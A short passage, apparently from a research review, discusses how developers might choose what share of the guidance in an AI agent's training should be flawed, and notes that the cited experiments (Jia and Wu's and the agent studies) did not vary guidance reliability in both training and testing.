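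To choose what share of the training guidance should be flawed, developers would need to vary the guidance's reliability in both training and testing. Jia and Wu varied it in training, using their answer marks. None of the agent experiments varied it in both, so they offer little help in deciding how many bad manuals to include in training for an agent whose manuals are wrong, say, one time in twenty.
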